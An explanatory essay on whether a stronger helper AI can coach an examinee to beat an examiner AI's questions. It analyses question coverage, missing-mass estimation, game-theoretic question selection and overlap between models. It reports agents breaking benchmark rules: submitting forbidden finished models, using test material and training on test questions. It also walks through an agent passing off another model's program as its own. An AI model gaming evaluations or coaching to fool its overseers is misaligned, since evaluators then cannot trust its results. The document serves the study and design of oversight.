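# Examiner against helper: can equally capable AI predict the questions of an understanding test?

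## What are the examiner and the helper competing over?

In an understanding test, someone hands in a piece of work, such as an essay, a proof or a program, and an examiner asks questions about it to judge whether that person understands it. Universities have long held oral tests of this kind, called viva voce exams, which are best known for doctoral theses. Now that language models write passable essays and code, some teachers have revived the format for ordinary coursework, and anyone who uses an AI system can question it about its work in the same way.

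The test has long been vulnerable to candidates who had someone else do the work and coach them. Now an examiner can have a language model write the questions, and the coach can have another model guess them beforehand. If the two models are about equally good, it is far from obvious which side has the advantage.

The examinee, a person or an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through a task on its own), hands in work and answers questions about it alone. The examiner asks the questions and decides who passes. The helper is stronger than the examinee and may have done the work. It prepares the examinee beforehand, but the examinee cannot reach it during the examination.

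Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to write a program that draws up the weekly rota for a ward's nurses. The agent runs on a small, cheap model and passes the job to a much stronger one. The stronger model writes a good program. The program fills the night shifts, then the day shifts, and then keeps swapping shifts between nurses for as long as a swap satisfies more of their requests. The agent hands in the program as its own work.

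### From the first draft to the grade

Before the agent hands anything in, the stronger model also builds a package, which is everything the helper gives the examinee in advance. Here it contains a walkthrough of the code, a list of likely questions and an answer to each. The prepared answer to "why fill the night shifts first?" is that few nurses are qualified for nights, so a program that left those shifts until last might have no qualified nurse left to assign.

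After the lock, nobody can change the submission, and the helper can't add to the package. The examiner produces questions only after this point, usually with a question generator, which is a language model instructed to turn a submission into questions. The agent answers with the package at hand, and the examiner grades the answers. Unlike a human examinee, who would have to memorise the package, an AI agent can bring it as text, up to the amount its model can read at once, so forgetting is a smaller worry than gaps in what the helper wrote.

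An examinee that can still reach the helper during the test can relay each question, so nobody needs to predict anything. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, describe a typed examination run by language models at the University of Illinois. To prevent such relaying, they piloted the end-of-semester version under supervision on locked-down computers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, examined New York University students in their own homes and concede that a fluent student repeating answers from a headset might leave no sign in the transcript or the video. An AI agent can be easier to isolate if the examiner can run it on a machine with no network. A model that runs on its maker's servers needs a connection to them, and the examiner then has to trust that nothing else is answering over that connection.

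### Why a correct result may not be enough

The hospital could skip the examination and just check whether the rotas work. That might be sensible for a single program, but it becomes a problem when the result is supposed to be evidence about the agent.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *PostTrainBench*, which measured whether AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Each agent had ten hours and one graphics processor to raise a raw model's score on a chosen benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the finished versions released by the models' makers averaged 51.1%. An agent could have more than doubled the best average by submitting the makers' versions, but the rules forbade this. After repeated failed attempts at training, one agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted a finished version anyway and admitted it in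 a comment in its script. The submitted model may have been good, but its score didn't measure how well Kimi K2.5 could train a model.

So whoever sets the task has a reason to make the method part of the goal, by asking the agent to solve the task by its own reasoning and be ready to explain that reasoning. Such wording can affect whether agents cheat. In preliminary experiments for *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents given loose instructions apparently assumed that anything was allowed for a high score, and several trained on the test questions. An added instruction to log results eliminated explicit cheating in all three runs that included it, but lowered accuracy by roughly 8%. Three runs are very few, and an agent can still ignore an instruction.

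Some results are also hard for anyone to check well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise agents against human review, the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument comes without a measured error rate, but it gives reviewers a reason to probe the reasoning behind a result even when the result looks right.

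Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the underlying problem formally. An overseer B gives an agent A a reward B(y) for an output y, and wants A to do its best by B's real preferences, U. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, roughly one whose errors A cannot foresee, then A serves those preferences by pursuing the reward. According to the entry, this is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A. The rota is an example of how it can fail. The hospital wants to reward an agent that can design scheduling programs, but it sees only the program. The agent knows where the program came from, so it can tell exactly how the hospital will misjudge it.

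In PostTrainBench, an AI judge could read each run's code and training scripts. A program written elsewhere and submitted complete may come with no such record of how it was made, so the examiner would have only the submission, the agent and what the agent can say about it.

Alan Turing (1950) described this sort of questioning in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He imagined an interrogator asking a machine that had written a sonnet why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replying that it wouldn't scan. Turing noted that people use the viva voce to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He contrasted the machine's replies with an "easy contrivance", such as a recording of somebody reading a sonnet with switches to turn it on at suitable moments, and thought that satisfactory and sustained answers would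 rule the contrivance out. The helper's package is in effect a very large recording with very good switches, so Turing's inference holds only if nobody can make the recording long enough to cover the examiner's questions.

### Three strengths, and which of them are equal

Three abilities matter: how well the examiner writes questions and judges answers, how well the helper solves the task and predicts questions, and how well the examinee answers unaided. Capability parity means that the examiner and helper have comparably strong AI, so the first two abilities are comparable. It doesn't constrain the examinee's ability or require both sides to have the same time or money. For example, a helper may spend a week on a package for a twenty-minute examination.

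If the examinee is as strong as the helper, the examiner and the helper have nothing to compete over. When a strong agent is asked what the scheduling program would do if two of the four night-qualified nurses fell ill in the same week, it reads the code and works out the answer without needing a package. A pass is correct, because the agent understands the program. A very weak agent cannot use a package even if it has one. For example, it fails to recognize that "what goes wrong if you assign days before nights?" is the question about night shifts in other words.

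In the hard case, which lies between these, the examinee is strong enough to recognise a question, find the prepared answer and rephrase it, but too weak to work out a missing answer. With the package, it can sound like the helper as long as the helper foresaw the questions. This is the examinee the hospital has to worry about, with one strong model helping it and another questioning it.

Strong agents cut corners too. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer among their agents, also drew the most flags for using forbidden test material, twelve in 84 runs. A strong agent may well submit work it did not do, but questioning is a poor way to catch this because of what a pass can certify.

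### Understanding the program and having written it

A pass might mean that the examinee understands the submission, in the sense that it can work out correct answers about the submission that nobody has worked out for it. Or it might mean that the examinee produced the submission. Examiners often want to know whether the examinee produced the submission, but test for understanding instead.

The prompt in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) shows the shift from one to the other. It instructs a language model to determine whether a student is "the genuine author" of an essay by judging the depth, coherence and accuracy of the student's answers. In the published demonstration, Drake answered questions about his own undergraduate essay, and the model correctly identified him as the author with 95 out of 100 confidence. But a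 colleague who had studied the essay closely could also have given deep, coherent and accurate answers, and the demonstration did not include such a person.

An agent can understand a program without having produced it, or produce one without understanding it. One agent may have studied the helper's scheduling program until it understood it, without having written any of it. Another may have produced a rota program by generating ten thousand at random and keeping the one that scored best, and it may have no idea why that program works.

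LLVM, an open-source project that builds compiler tools, has a contribution policy that requires each property in a different place. Contributors may use any tools they like, provided they can answer questions about their work during review. But the policy forbids AI tools for issues labelled "good first issue", because those issues exist so that newcomers can learn by fixing them. Questions in review can enforce the general rule fairly well but not the ban, since a newcomer who let a model write the fix and then studied it would still answer them well.

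An examiner who treats understanding as evidence of authorship assumes that people rarely understand work they did not do. This often holds for unprepared students. Ipeirotis and Rizakos report that many of their students handed in thoughtful project analyses but could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. Preparation weakens the assumption. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a student who rehearses until able to answer arbitrary follow-up questions has learned the material. That is correct if a pass certifies understanding, but the student may still not have done the work, which matters if a pass certifies authorship.

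If the hospital needs the agent to maintain the scheduling program as the ward's rules change, the agent only has to understand the program, and how it came to understand it hardly matters. If the hospital wants to know whether the agent could write the next program alone, questions about this one give indirect evidence, and it would be better to give the agent a new task under supervision. The examiner and the helper are competing over the agent's understanding because its answers can be direct evidence of that.

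### False passes and false fails

The verdict can be wrong in two ways. An examinee without the required understanding can pass (a false pass), or an examinee with it can fail (a false fail). The share of examinees without the understanding who pass is *a*, and the share of examinees with it who fail is *b*.

It is easy to get either rate to zero if the other doesn't matter. An examiner who fails everybody has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and one who passes everybody has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. An examiner who ignores the answers and passes a random fraction *q* has *a* = *q* and *b* = 1 − *q*, so the two rates always add up to 1. A test carries information about understanding only if *a* + *b* is below 1, and it is worth having only if the sum is well below 1.

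To see what the helper can do to such a test, take a hundred agents of which fifty understand their programs, and let both error rates be 10%. Forty-five agents with understanding pass and so do five without it, so 90% of passes are deserved. Now give the other fifty agents packages good enough to lift *a* to 60%. Thirty of them pass, and the deserved share drops to 45 in 75, or 60%. (The rates are invented and the arithmetic is general.)

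The examiner can respond with stranger questions, such as what the scheduling program does on the night the clocks go back and a shift lasts an hour longer. The helper may not have anticipated that question, but an agent that understands the program well may also get it wrong, in which case *b* rises while *a* falls. The examiner wins by keeping both low. The helper succeeds if *a* rises, and it also does damage if the examiner can keep *a* low only by failing agents that deserve to pass.

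Some errors have nothing to do with a helper. Challen and Zilles tested their system on a simulated student that knew everything but gave only one fact per question. Their rules capped such a student at the second of four grades, but the system awarded the top grade because its own probing questions had supplied terms that the student should have had to produce. An examiner that supplies terms this way can also pass candidates whom nobody coached. Graders are also inconsistent. When the two authors independently marked the same ten transcripts, they gave identical grades on only six. An exam may also fail students who know the material. One of the New York students wrote that the difficulty was sometimes putting thoughts into English under pressure, and had little to do with knowing the material.

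Counting false passes therefore overstates the helper's success. The fair measure is how much the package raises *a* when the examiner, the questions' difficulty and the grading are held fixed. If 10% of agents without understanding would have passed anyway and 60% pass with packages, the helper has raised *a* by 50 percentage points. The size of the increase depends first on coverage, the probability that the package already contains an answer to the question asked.

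## How likely is it that the helper has prepared the question asked?

The helper doesn't need to prepare for every wording of a question, because one answer, such as the one about filling the night shifts first, works for many wordings. A question class is the set of all questions that one prepared answer would work for. The helper has to anticipate the classes and can leave the wording to the examinee.

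Suppose the generator, given the rota program, asks a question from class 1 with probability g₁, from class 2 with probability g₂, and so on, where the probabilities add up to 1. The helper has time to prepare K classes. If it knows the probabilities, it should prepare the K most likely classes. Coverage is then the sum of the K largest probabilities. For example, if the four most likely classes come up 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, a package with four answers can reach 50% coverage.

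### Even and uneven questions

Examiners usually ask more than one question. Suppose a teacher picks three different topics at random from a list of 40, and a student has prepared 30 of the 40. The chance that the student has prepared the first topic is 30/40. If so, the chance for the second is 29/39, and if the student has prepared that one too, the chance for the third is 28/38. Multiplying the three fractions gives a 41% chance that the student has prepared all three topics, so a student who has prepared three quarters of the list will still meet an unprepared topic more often than not.

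The examiner could try to make the student's odds much worse by having far more possible questions. Suppose an AI question generator draws on 1,000 equally likely classes of question, and the helper has prepared 100. Any one question then has a 10% chance of falling in a prepared class, and three independent questions have only a 0.1% chance of all doing so.

However, the generator may well produce some classes more often than others. Suppose that probability falls as 1/rank, so that the most likely class comes up twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. This is Zipf's law, which word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow. The most likely class then accounts for about 13% of questions, and the 100 most likely together account for 69%. If the helper has prepared answers for those 100 classes, it can cover all three questions of a test 33% of the time, assuming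 the questions are independent. That is more than 300 times its chance if all 1,000 classes were equally likely.

If the pattern stays the same, adding classes helps the examiner little. With 10,000 classes, the same 100 answers still cover 53% of questions, and halving the original 69% takes about 1.8 million classes. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, described this problem in year-round computerised tests, where examinees can remember questions and pass them on. He found that, with the methods then used to limit how often each question appeared, a pool of questions had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly, which he considered unaffordable. Language models have made extra questions much cheaper, but they only help if the generator actually uses them.

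Passwords show how large the effect can be. In *Picking vs. Guessing Secrets*, Khouzani, Mardziel and colleagues (2015) examined the leaked passwords of about 32 million users of the gaming site RockYou. Of these users, 290,729 had chosen "123456", so guessing that password opens about one account in 110. If the more than eleven million different passwords on the list were equally common, a single guess would open fewer than one account in eleven million.

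The helper benefits less from unevenness as it approaches full coverage. In the example with 1,000 classes, the first 100 answers give 69% coverage, but the helper needs about 470 to reach 90%, because each remaining class is rare and its answer adds very little.

Prepared answers raise the chance that an examinee without understanding passes the test. Suppose such an examinee answers every prepared question correctly, fails 90% of the others, and must get all three questions right. With no prepared answers, it passes the test 0.1% of the time. With 100 prepared answers, it passes 0.7% of the time if the 1,000 classes of question are equally likely, and 38% of the time if the probability of a class is proportional to 1/rank. An examiner who knows only that its generator can produce a thousand different questions can't tell which of the last two rates applies.

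### If the helper can run the examiner's generator

A helper rarely knows the probabilities. But if it can run the same generator on the same submission, it can do so N times and prepare an answer for every class that comes up. A single run misses class i with probability 1 − gᵢ, so all N runs miss it with probability (1 − gᵢ)ᴺ. The examiner then asks about that class with probability gᵢ. Adding up these losses over all classes gives

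expected coverage = 1 − Σ gᵢ(1 − gᵢ)ᴺ

For the teacher's 40 equally likely topics, 100 runs give an expected coverage of 92%. For 1,000 equally likely classes, 200 runs give only 18%. If probability falls as 1/rank, the same 200 runs give 59%. They produce only about 108 different classes because the common ones repeat, but those are mostly the classes worth preparing. A helper that knew the probabilities and prepared the 108 most likely classes would reach 70%, which is 11 percentage points higher. A helper that doesn't know them can make up the difference by running the generator more often, since 1,000 runs give 79%.

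These are averages, and an unlucky helper could do worse, but luck matters little over many runs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound that holds for any set of probabilities. The chance that N samples miss at least ε more of the total probability than they do on average is at most e^(−ε²N). For 1,000 runs and an excess of 10 percentage points, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

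### Estimating what the package misses

The helper can't calculate its coverage from the formula because it doesn't know the probabilities gᵢ. To find out how good its package is, it would have to estimate how often the examiner will ask questions that never came up in the helper's own runs.

Statisticians call this quantity the missing mass, the total probability of everything missing from a sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Biologists face the same problem when they decide how many more genomes they need to sequence to find most of the genetic variants in a population.

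To compute the Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, the helper divides the number of classes that came up exactly once by the number of runs. If 82 classes came up exactly once in 200 runs, the package misses about 82/200, or 41%, of what the examiner might ask.

To see why this works, set aside one of the 200 questions and check whether the other 199 would have led the helper to prepare for it. They would not if its class appears nowhere else in the sample, which means that the class came up exactly once. Doing this for each of the 200 questions in turn, the helper finds that 82 of them would have caught it out. Each of these questions came from the same generator as the examiner's question will, so 41% is a fair estimate of how often 199 runs leave a gap. With 200 runs the gap is very slightly smaller. (In the 1/rank example, 82 is about the number of classes that one should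 expect to see once, and 41% is indeed what 200 runs miss on average.)

The error is usually small enough for the helper's purposes. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, under the least favourable probabilities, the mean squared error after N runs is between 0.6080/N and 0.6179/N. With 200 runs, the typical error is then about 5.6 percentage points. The paper also proves that no other estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/N, which is a typical error of about 3.5 points for 200 runs.

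It is much harder to tell a gap of 1% from a gap of 0.1%. If a generator asks one standard question 99% of the time and otherwise picks from thousands of rare ones, the helper has a 61% chance of seeing only the standard question in 50 runs. No class has then come up exactly once, so the estimate is zero, while the true gap is 1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can get the relative size of the gap right for all possible probabilities, however large the sample, so some assumption about the rare classes is necessary. Even with a suitable assumption, the error can shrink slowly. The results in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) imply that if the probabilities fall as 1/rank², halving the relative error takes roughly sixteen times as many runs.

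In a three-question examination, the difference between a gap of 1% and one of 0.1% hardly matters, because the examinee would pass almost every time with either. It would matter in an examination with hundreds of questions, which an AI examinee could sit without getting tired.

The examiner can use the estimate too, and probably should. It can run its generator a few hundred times on a submission and count the classes of question that come up only once. From that count it can estimate how much a helper with the same generator would still miss after the same number of runs. If hardly any class comes up only once, a helper could work through nearly all of the generator's classes in an afternoon.

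### Choosing questions against a prepared examinee

So far the examiner has asked whatever questions its generator tends to produce. An examiner that expects a helper can also change how often it asks each class of question, and the helper can then change what it prepares.

Questions also differ in how well they expose a lack of understanding. Let dᵢ be the probability that an examinee without understanding fails a question from class i when it has no prepared answer. This probability is low for "what does the program do?", since almost anyone can give an acceptable answer, and high for "what happens if two of the four night-qualified nurses fall ill?" We number the classes so that d₁ is the highest, and assume for now that a prepared answer always passes.

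The examiner wants each question to have a high probability of catching such an examinee, and the helper wants that probability to be low. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If the examiner always asked the same question, the helper would prepare it, so the examiner has to choose at random. The helper must likewise choose at random what to prepare. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a game has a definite value if each side has finitely many options. *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games* (Emadi and Bhattacharya, 2020) states that one player has a random strategy that wins at least this value on average, and the other has one that loses at most this much on average, whatever the opponent does.

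The value can be derived in a few steps. Suppose the examiner asks class i with probability xᵢ. If the helper hasn't prepared that class, it contributes xᵢdᵢ to the probability of detection, so the helper's best reply is to prepare the K classes for which xᵢdᵢ is largest. The examiner can make sure that no class stands out by making all these products equal. It picks m classes and asks each with a probability proportional to 1/dᵢ. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so each product equals 1 divided by the sum of the 1/dᵢ. Whichever K classes the helper prepares, m − K remain, and the examiner is guaranteed a detection probability per question of

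(m − K) / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₘ)

The classes with the highest dᵢ make the denominator smallest, so the examiner should use the m most revealing classes. It then tries every m larger than K and keeps the one that gives the highest result, V.

The examiner can't guarantee a success probability above V, because the helper can prepare a random selection of classes that keeps every question to at most V. The selection includes class i with probability 1 − V/dᵢ if dᵢ is larger than V, and never otherwise. For a question from a class with dᵢ above V, the examinee is unprepared with probability V/dᵢ and is then caught with probability dᵢ, so the question succeeds with probability V. Any other question succeeds with probability dᵢ, which is at most V. This plan is within the helper's capacity because, for the examiner's best m, the selection probabilities add up to m − V(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ), which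 is exactly K by the definition of V.

This derivation also applies outside examinations. Emadi and Bhattacharya study an attacker who chooses targets and a defender who can protect only some of them, and with a single attack their solution reduces to the same formula. In *Game-Theoretic Question Selection for Tests*, Li and Conitzer (2017) compare a test taker who memorises answers to a defender protecting certain questions, and the tester to the attacker. They also mention weapons inspectors, who can visit a few suspect sites while the inspected country can clean up a few.

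For example, an examiner might have ten strong questions with d = 0.9 and thirty weak ones with d = 0.5, and the helper might be able to prepare ten questions.

| How the examiner chooses | Helper's best reply | Detection per question |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ten strong questions | Prepare those ten | 0 |
| Only the thirty weak questions, equally often | Prepare any ten of them | 0.33 |
| All forty, equally often | Prepare the ten strong ones | 0.375 |
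| All forty, in proportion to 1/d | Any ten are equally good | 0.42 |

An examiner that just asks its ten best questions does worst of all. This mistake is easy to make because those questions would have a detection probability of 0.9 against an examinee without a package.

In the optimal mixture, each weak question comes up 2.8% of the time and each strong one only 1.6%. Asking the strong questions less often makes them less useful to prepare. If the examiner asked all forty equally often, the helper would use all ten of its answers on the strong questions, leaving only weak ones unprepared. At the optimal frequencies, preparing any question lowers the examinee's risk by the same 1.4 percentage points. The helper's best plan is then to prepare, on average, about 5.3 of the ten strong questions and 4.7 of the thirty weak ones. Some strong questions therefore stay unprepared, and the examiner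 gets some use out of them.

Some questions are too weak to include. If the thirty weak questions had d = 0.1 and the helper could prepare only five answers, the examiner should ask only the ten strong questions, which would give it 0.45. Spreading its questions evenly over all forty would give it 0.19. In general, a class belongs in the mixture only if its dᵢ is higher than what the examiner can guarantee without it.

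Li and Conitzer compared optimal and uniform choices of questions on simulated tests. When each type of test taker found a random set of questions hard, the uniform choice did fairly well. When the questions were ranked by difficulty, so that anyone who could solve a hard question could also solve every easier one, the optimal choice was worth several times as much to the tester as the uniform one. Real examinations are probably closer to the ranked case, where a uniform choice wastes many picks on questions that nearly everyone can answer.

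How often the examiner should ask each question depends on what the examiner loses when the helper has prepared for it. The loss is greater for a strong question, so strong questions should be rarer. Khouzani and colleagues analyse someone who picks a password against an attacker with a limited number of guesses. The best choice there is uniform over a set of the passwords that are easier to remember, because a guessed password does the same damage whichever one it is. Li and Conitzer found that a pass-or-fail test of a single question always has an optimal strategy that is also uniform over some subset of the questions. In their model, each type of test taker either can or cannot answer a given question without memorising, with no probabilities in between.

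The examiner doesn't have to keep its mixture secret. In Li and Conitzer's model, the tester does no worse if test takers learn its probabilities, for example from people who have already sat the test. In the example, detection is 0.42 even if the helper knows all forty probabilities. But the helper must not know which questions the random draw will select, and protecting that draw is a separate problem.

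If the examiner draws three questions independently from the optimal mixture, an examinee without understanding passes all three at most 19% of the time, whatever its package contains. Drawing the questions jointly could lower that figure, for instance by avoiding repeats. However, Li and Conitzer proved that finding the best joint choice for pass-or-fail tests with several questions is NP-hard or coNP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Independent draws are probably good enough in practice.

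### What changes when the assumptions fail

These results assume that questions fall into clean classes and are independent, that recall is perfect, and that prepared answers always pass. A real examination doesn't exactly meet any of these assumptions.

An answer prepared for one class of questions may partly answer a question in another, as when an answer about night shifts half answers a question about weekend shifts. Coverage then has to count partial matches, weighting each question by the probability that the best available answer is good enough. A helper can also overestimate its coverage by drawing the classes too broadly. If it files "why fill the night shifts first when three of the four qualified nurses are on leave?" under its general question about night shifts, it will count the question as answered when it isn't. The Good–Turing estimate will also overstate coverage, because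 broad classes rarely come up only once.

Independence between questions matters most when estimating the chance that the helper has prepared several questions rather than one. If the helper has a 69% chance of having prepared any one question, it has a 33% chance of having prepared all three of a set of independent questions. If all three come from the same part of the program, so that the helper has prepared either all of them or none, the chance is 69%. If the examiner could choose the questions so that the helper was never unprepared for more than one of them, the chance would be 8%. So an examiner should spread its questions over different parts of the submission. Follow-up questions break independence in another way, because they depend on the examinee's previous answer and the helper has to prepare for whole conversations.

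If the examinee finds and uses the right prepared answer only 90% of the time, a coverage of 69% falls to an effective 62%, and the chance of getting through three questions on prepared answers alone falls from 33% to 24%. Recall also affects K. Li and Conitzer's test takers can memorise only so much, and that limit protects the test. But an AI agent that can read a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) has room for 5,000 answers of 200 tokens each, so the examiner can't count on the helper running out of room. The limit is more likely to be which classes the helper has thought of, which makes the formula for N runs a better guide than the sum of the K largest probabilities.

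A prepared answer may also fail because the helper got it wrong or the examiner marks it harshly. If this happens 10% of the time, the examiner's guaranteed detection in the example with forty questions rises only from 0.42 to 0.44. Such failures are also weak evidence that an examinee lacks understanding. If examinees who understand their programs fail questions just as often, and a single failed answer means failing the test, 27% of them will fail a three-question examination. Choosing questions by dᵢ alone can also increase false fails, because dᵢ describes only examinees without understanding.

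The game may not be exactly zero-sum either. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) describes tests in which the points a test taker loses on a question can differ from how much that question matters to the tester. A helper aiming for a high score may then prepare the questions that carry the most points and neglect ones that matter more to the examiner. This can only help the examiner, because the examiner's guarantee holds even against the most damaging preparation possible.

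The probabilities also depend on the submission, so a helper that writes it can look for a version that draws predictable questions.

Finally, the formula for N runs holds only if the helper has the examiner's generator. If it has to use another one, which asks about class i with probability hᵢ, then expected coverage becomes

1 − Σ gᵢ(1 − hᵢ)ᴺ

A class that the helper's generator never produces has hᵢ = 0 and stays unprepared after any number of runs. If such classes make up 30% of the examiner's questions, coverage cannot exceed 70%. The Good–Turing estimate does not detect this gap, because it measures only the chance that the helper's own generator will produce a new class. After enough runs the estimate will be close to zero, and the helper may wrongly conclude that its package is complete.

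## How much do questions from comparable AI models overlap?

A helper that isn't told which model will write the hospital's questions has to practise with another one. If both models tend to write the same questions about a rota program, this puts the helper at little disadvantage. But if the practice model never produces some of the examiner's questions, more practice runs won't prepare the helper for them.

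Two equally capable models can write equally good questions but focus on different parts of a program, so equal capability doesn't guarantee that their questions overlap. Most research on how similar models are is about their answers to open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor or a slogan, and less of it is about the questions they write.

### How alike are different models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests from real conversations with a chatbot, each with many acceptable answers. In their main study, 25 models each answered every request 50 times. To compare the answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

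Each model tended to repeat itself. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Rewording a request didn't always prevent such overlaps, which should make prediction easier for a helper that has to guess the examiner's instructions.

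A high similarity mostly shows that two texts are about the same thing, so these figures don't show that a helper can use almost any good model in place of the examiner's. One prepared answer could serve both "why does the program fill the night shifts first?" and "what would go wrong if it filled them last?" The question "how does the program fill the night shifts?" shares most of its words with the first of these but needs a different answer. Since all the examiner's questions are about one program, many pairs would probably get a high similarity whether or not one answer serves both.

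Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much of the similarity comes merely from answering the same request. They took the original study's answers and looked at pairs that answered one request with different ideas, for example by comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found 61.2% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times as many, so some convergence is left over, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. (Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline.)

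Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which the answers to "write a metaphor about time" seemed to form two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. They collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model note what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The 35 other comparisons were mostly rare. In the original study's data, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was only 3.3%.

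When one idea is very common and many others are rare, a helper has an advantage at first. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so a helper shouldn't expect every program to prompt an idea as common as the river was for time.

The original study also had no human answers to compare with, and people may well choose the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took a human baseline from an older collection of volunteers' answers. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, with about three human answers to each, and had 23 openly available models answer the same requests. The average similarity was 0.657 between two people, 0.750 between two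 models and 0.857 between two answers from one model. Different models' answers were thus more alike than different people's, but a helper would still do better with the examiner's own model. The comparison between models used a single embedding method, whereas the repetition within a model also appeared when the researchers counted shared sequences of letters.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. The study gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The answer to that prompt was "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories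 with human data. The 87 models from the major labs agreed slightly more than the whole group did, so small or unusual models didn't cause the concentration.

Parikh found that models asked to name a condiment said "mustard" 91% of the time when they didn't say "ketchup". If questions follow the same pattern, an examiner that skips the most obvious question to avoid being predicted will often ask the second most obvious one, and a helper can prepare for both.

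Longer answers can differ in more ways. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures of content, wording and layout. The researchers first had people judge how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. Comparing embeddings of whole answers correlated only moderately with these judgments (0.417), while matching the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606.

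They then rescaled each measure so that 1 means two models' answers are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are as far apart as answers picked at random. Whole-answer embeddings scored 0.905 and sentence matching 0.805, but the two measures of shared wording scored 0.505 and 0.341. The models expressed similar content in different words, which is acceptable for a helper because it can leave the wording to the examinee.

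The trend over time is less clear. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The families moved 10.0% closer together when measured by whole-answer embeddings, but 9.6% further apart when measured by sentence matching. By most measures, each model also repeated itself more. If questions follow the same pattern, knowing exactly which model the examiner uses becomes more useful to a helper. The study mostly tested smaller models, and the largest may behave differently.

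These studies measured answers to requests, usually with no document attached, rather than examination questions. Models' questions about a code submission could overlap more than those answers did, because the models all read the same code, or less, because several hundred lines of code allow far more questions than "name a tree" allows answers.

### Questions about the same text

In *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions*, Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the helper's. Before engineers build an ontology, which is a formal description of the things in a field and how they relate, they list the questions it should be able to answer. The researchers gave five models the same five project descriptions and asked each model for such a list. When comparing two models' lists, they counted a question as matched if its embedding was similar enough to that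 of some question on the other list.

The table shows the results for the three largest models. Topic similarity compares the average embeddings of the two lists, and overlap is the share of all questions from the two lists that had a match on the other list.

| Project | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1: topic similarity | Overlap | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2: topic similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
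| Combining music data | 0.57 | 0% | 0.57 | 0% |
| Museum collection | 0.74 | 0% | 0.54 | 0% |
| Bias in political news | 0.87 | 17.6% | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| Depression treatment | 0.89 | 23.8% | 0.85 | 0% |
| Recommending national parks | 0.91 | 56.2% | 0.88 | 31.1% |

Overlap was far lower than the studies of answers might suggest. Across all five models and five projects, 33 of the 50 comparisons produced no match. In the lists on political news, Gemini and Kimi K2 wrote about nearly the same subject on average, but fewer than one question in twenty had a counterpart.

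Overlap also depended heavily on the text. Alharbi and colleagues attribute the high figures for national parks to a narrow, well-defined task, and the zeros to broad descriptions that leave a model free to choose what matters. A rota program is probably more like the national parks, since it has one purpose and a handful of rules, while an essay or a research proposal may be more like the museum.

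However, these figures probably understate how many questions a determined helper could predict. Each model wrote one list of 8 to 35 questions, with its randomness set to zero, whereas a helper can generate thousands. Small samples overlap only modestly even if they come from two copies of one generator. In the earlier example of 1,000 classes whose probability falls as 1/rank, 20 questions from one copy cover about 29% of what the other copy will ask, and 1,000 questions cover 79%. The comparison is rough because a model avoids repeating itself within a list, so the list isn't quite a random sample. But the average overlap of 20% between Gemini and GPT-4.1 doesn't rule out that they would ask nearly the same questions if both ran for long enough.

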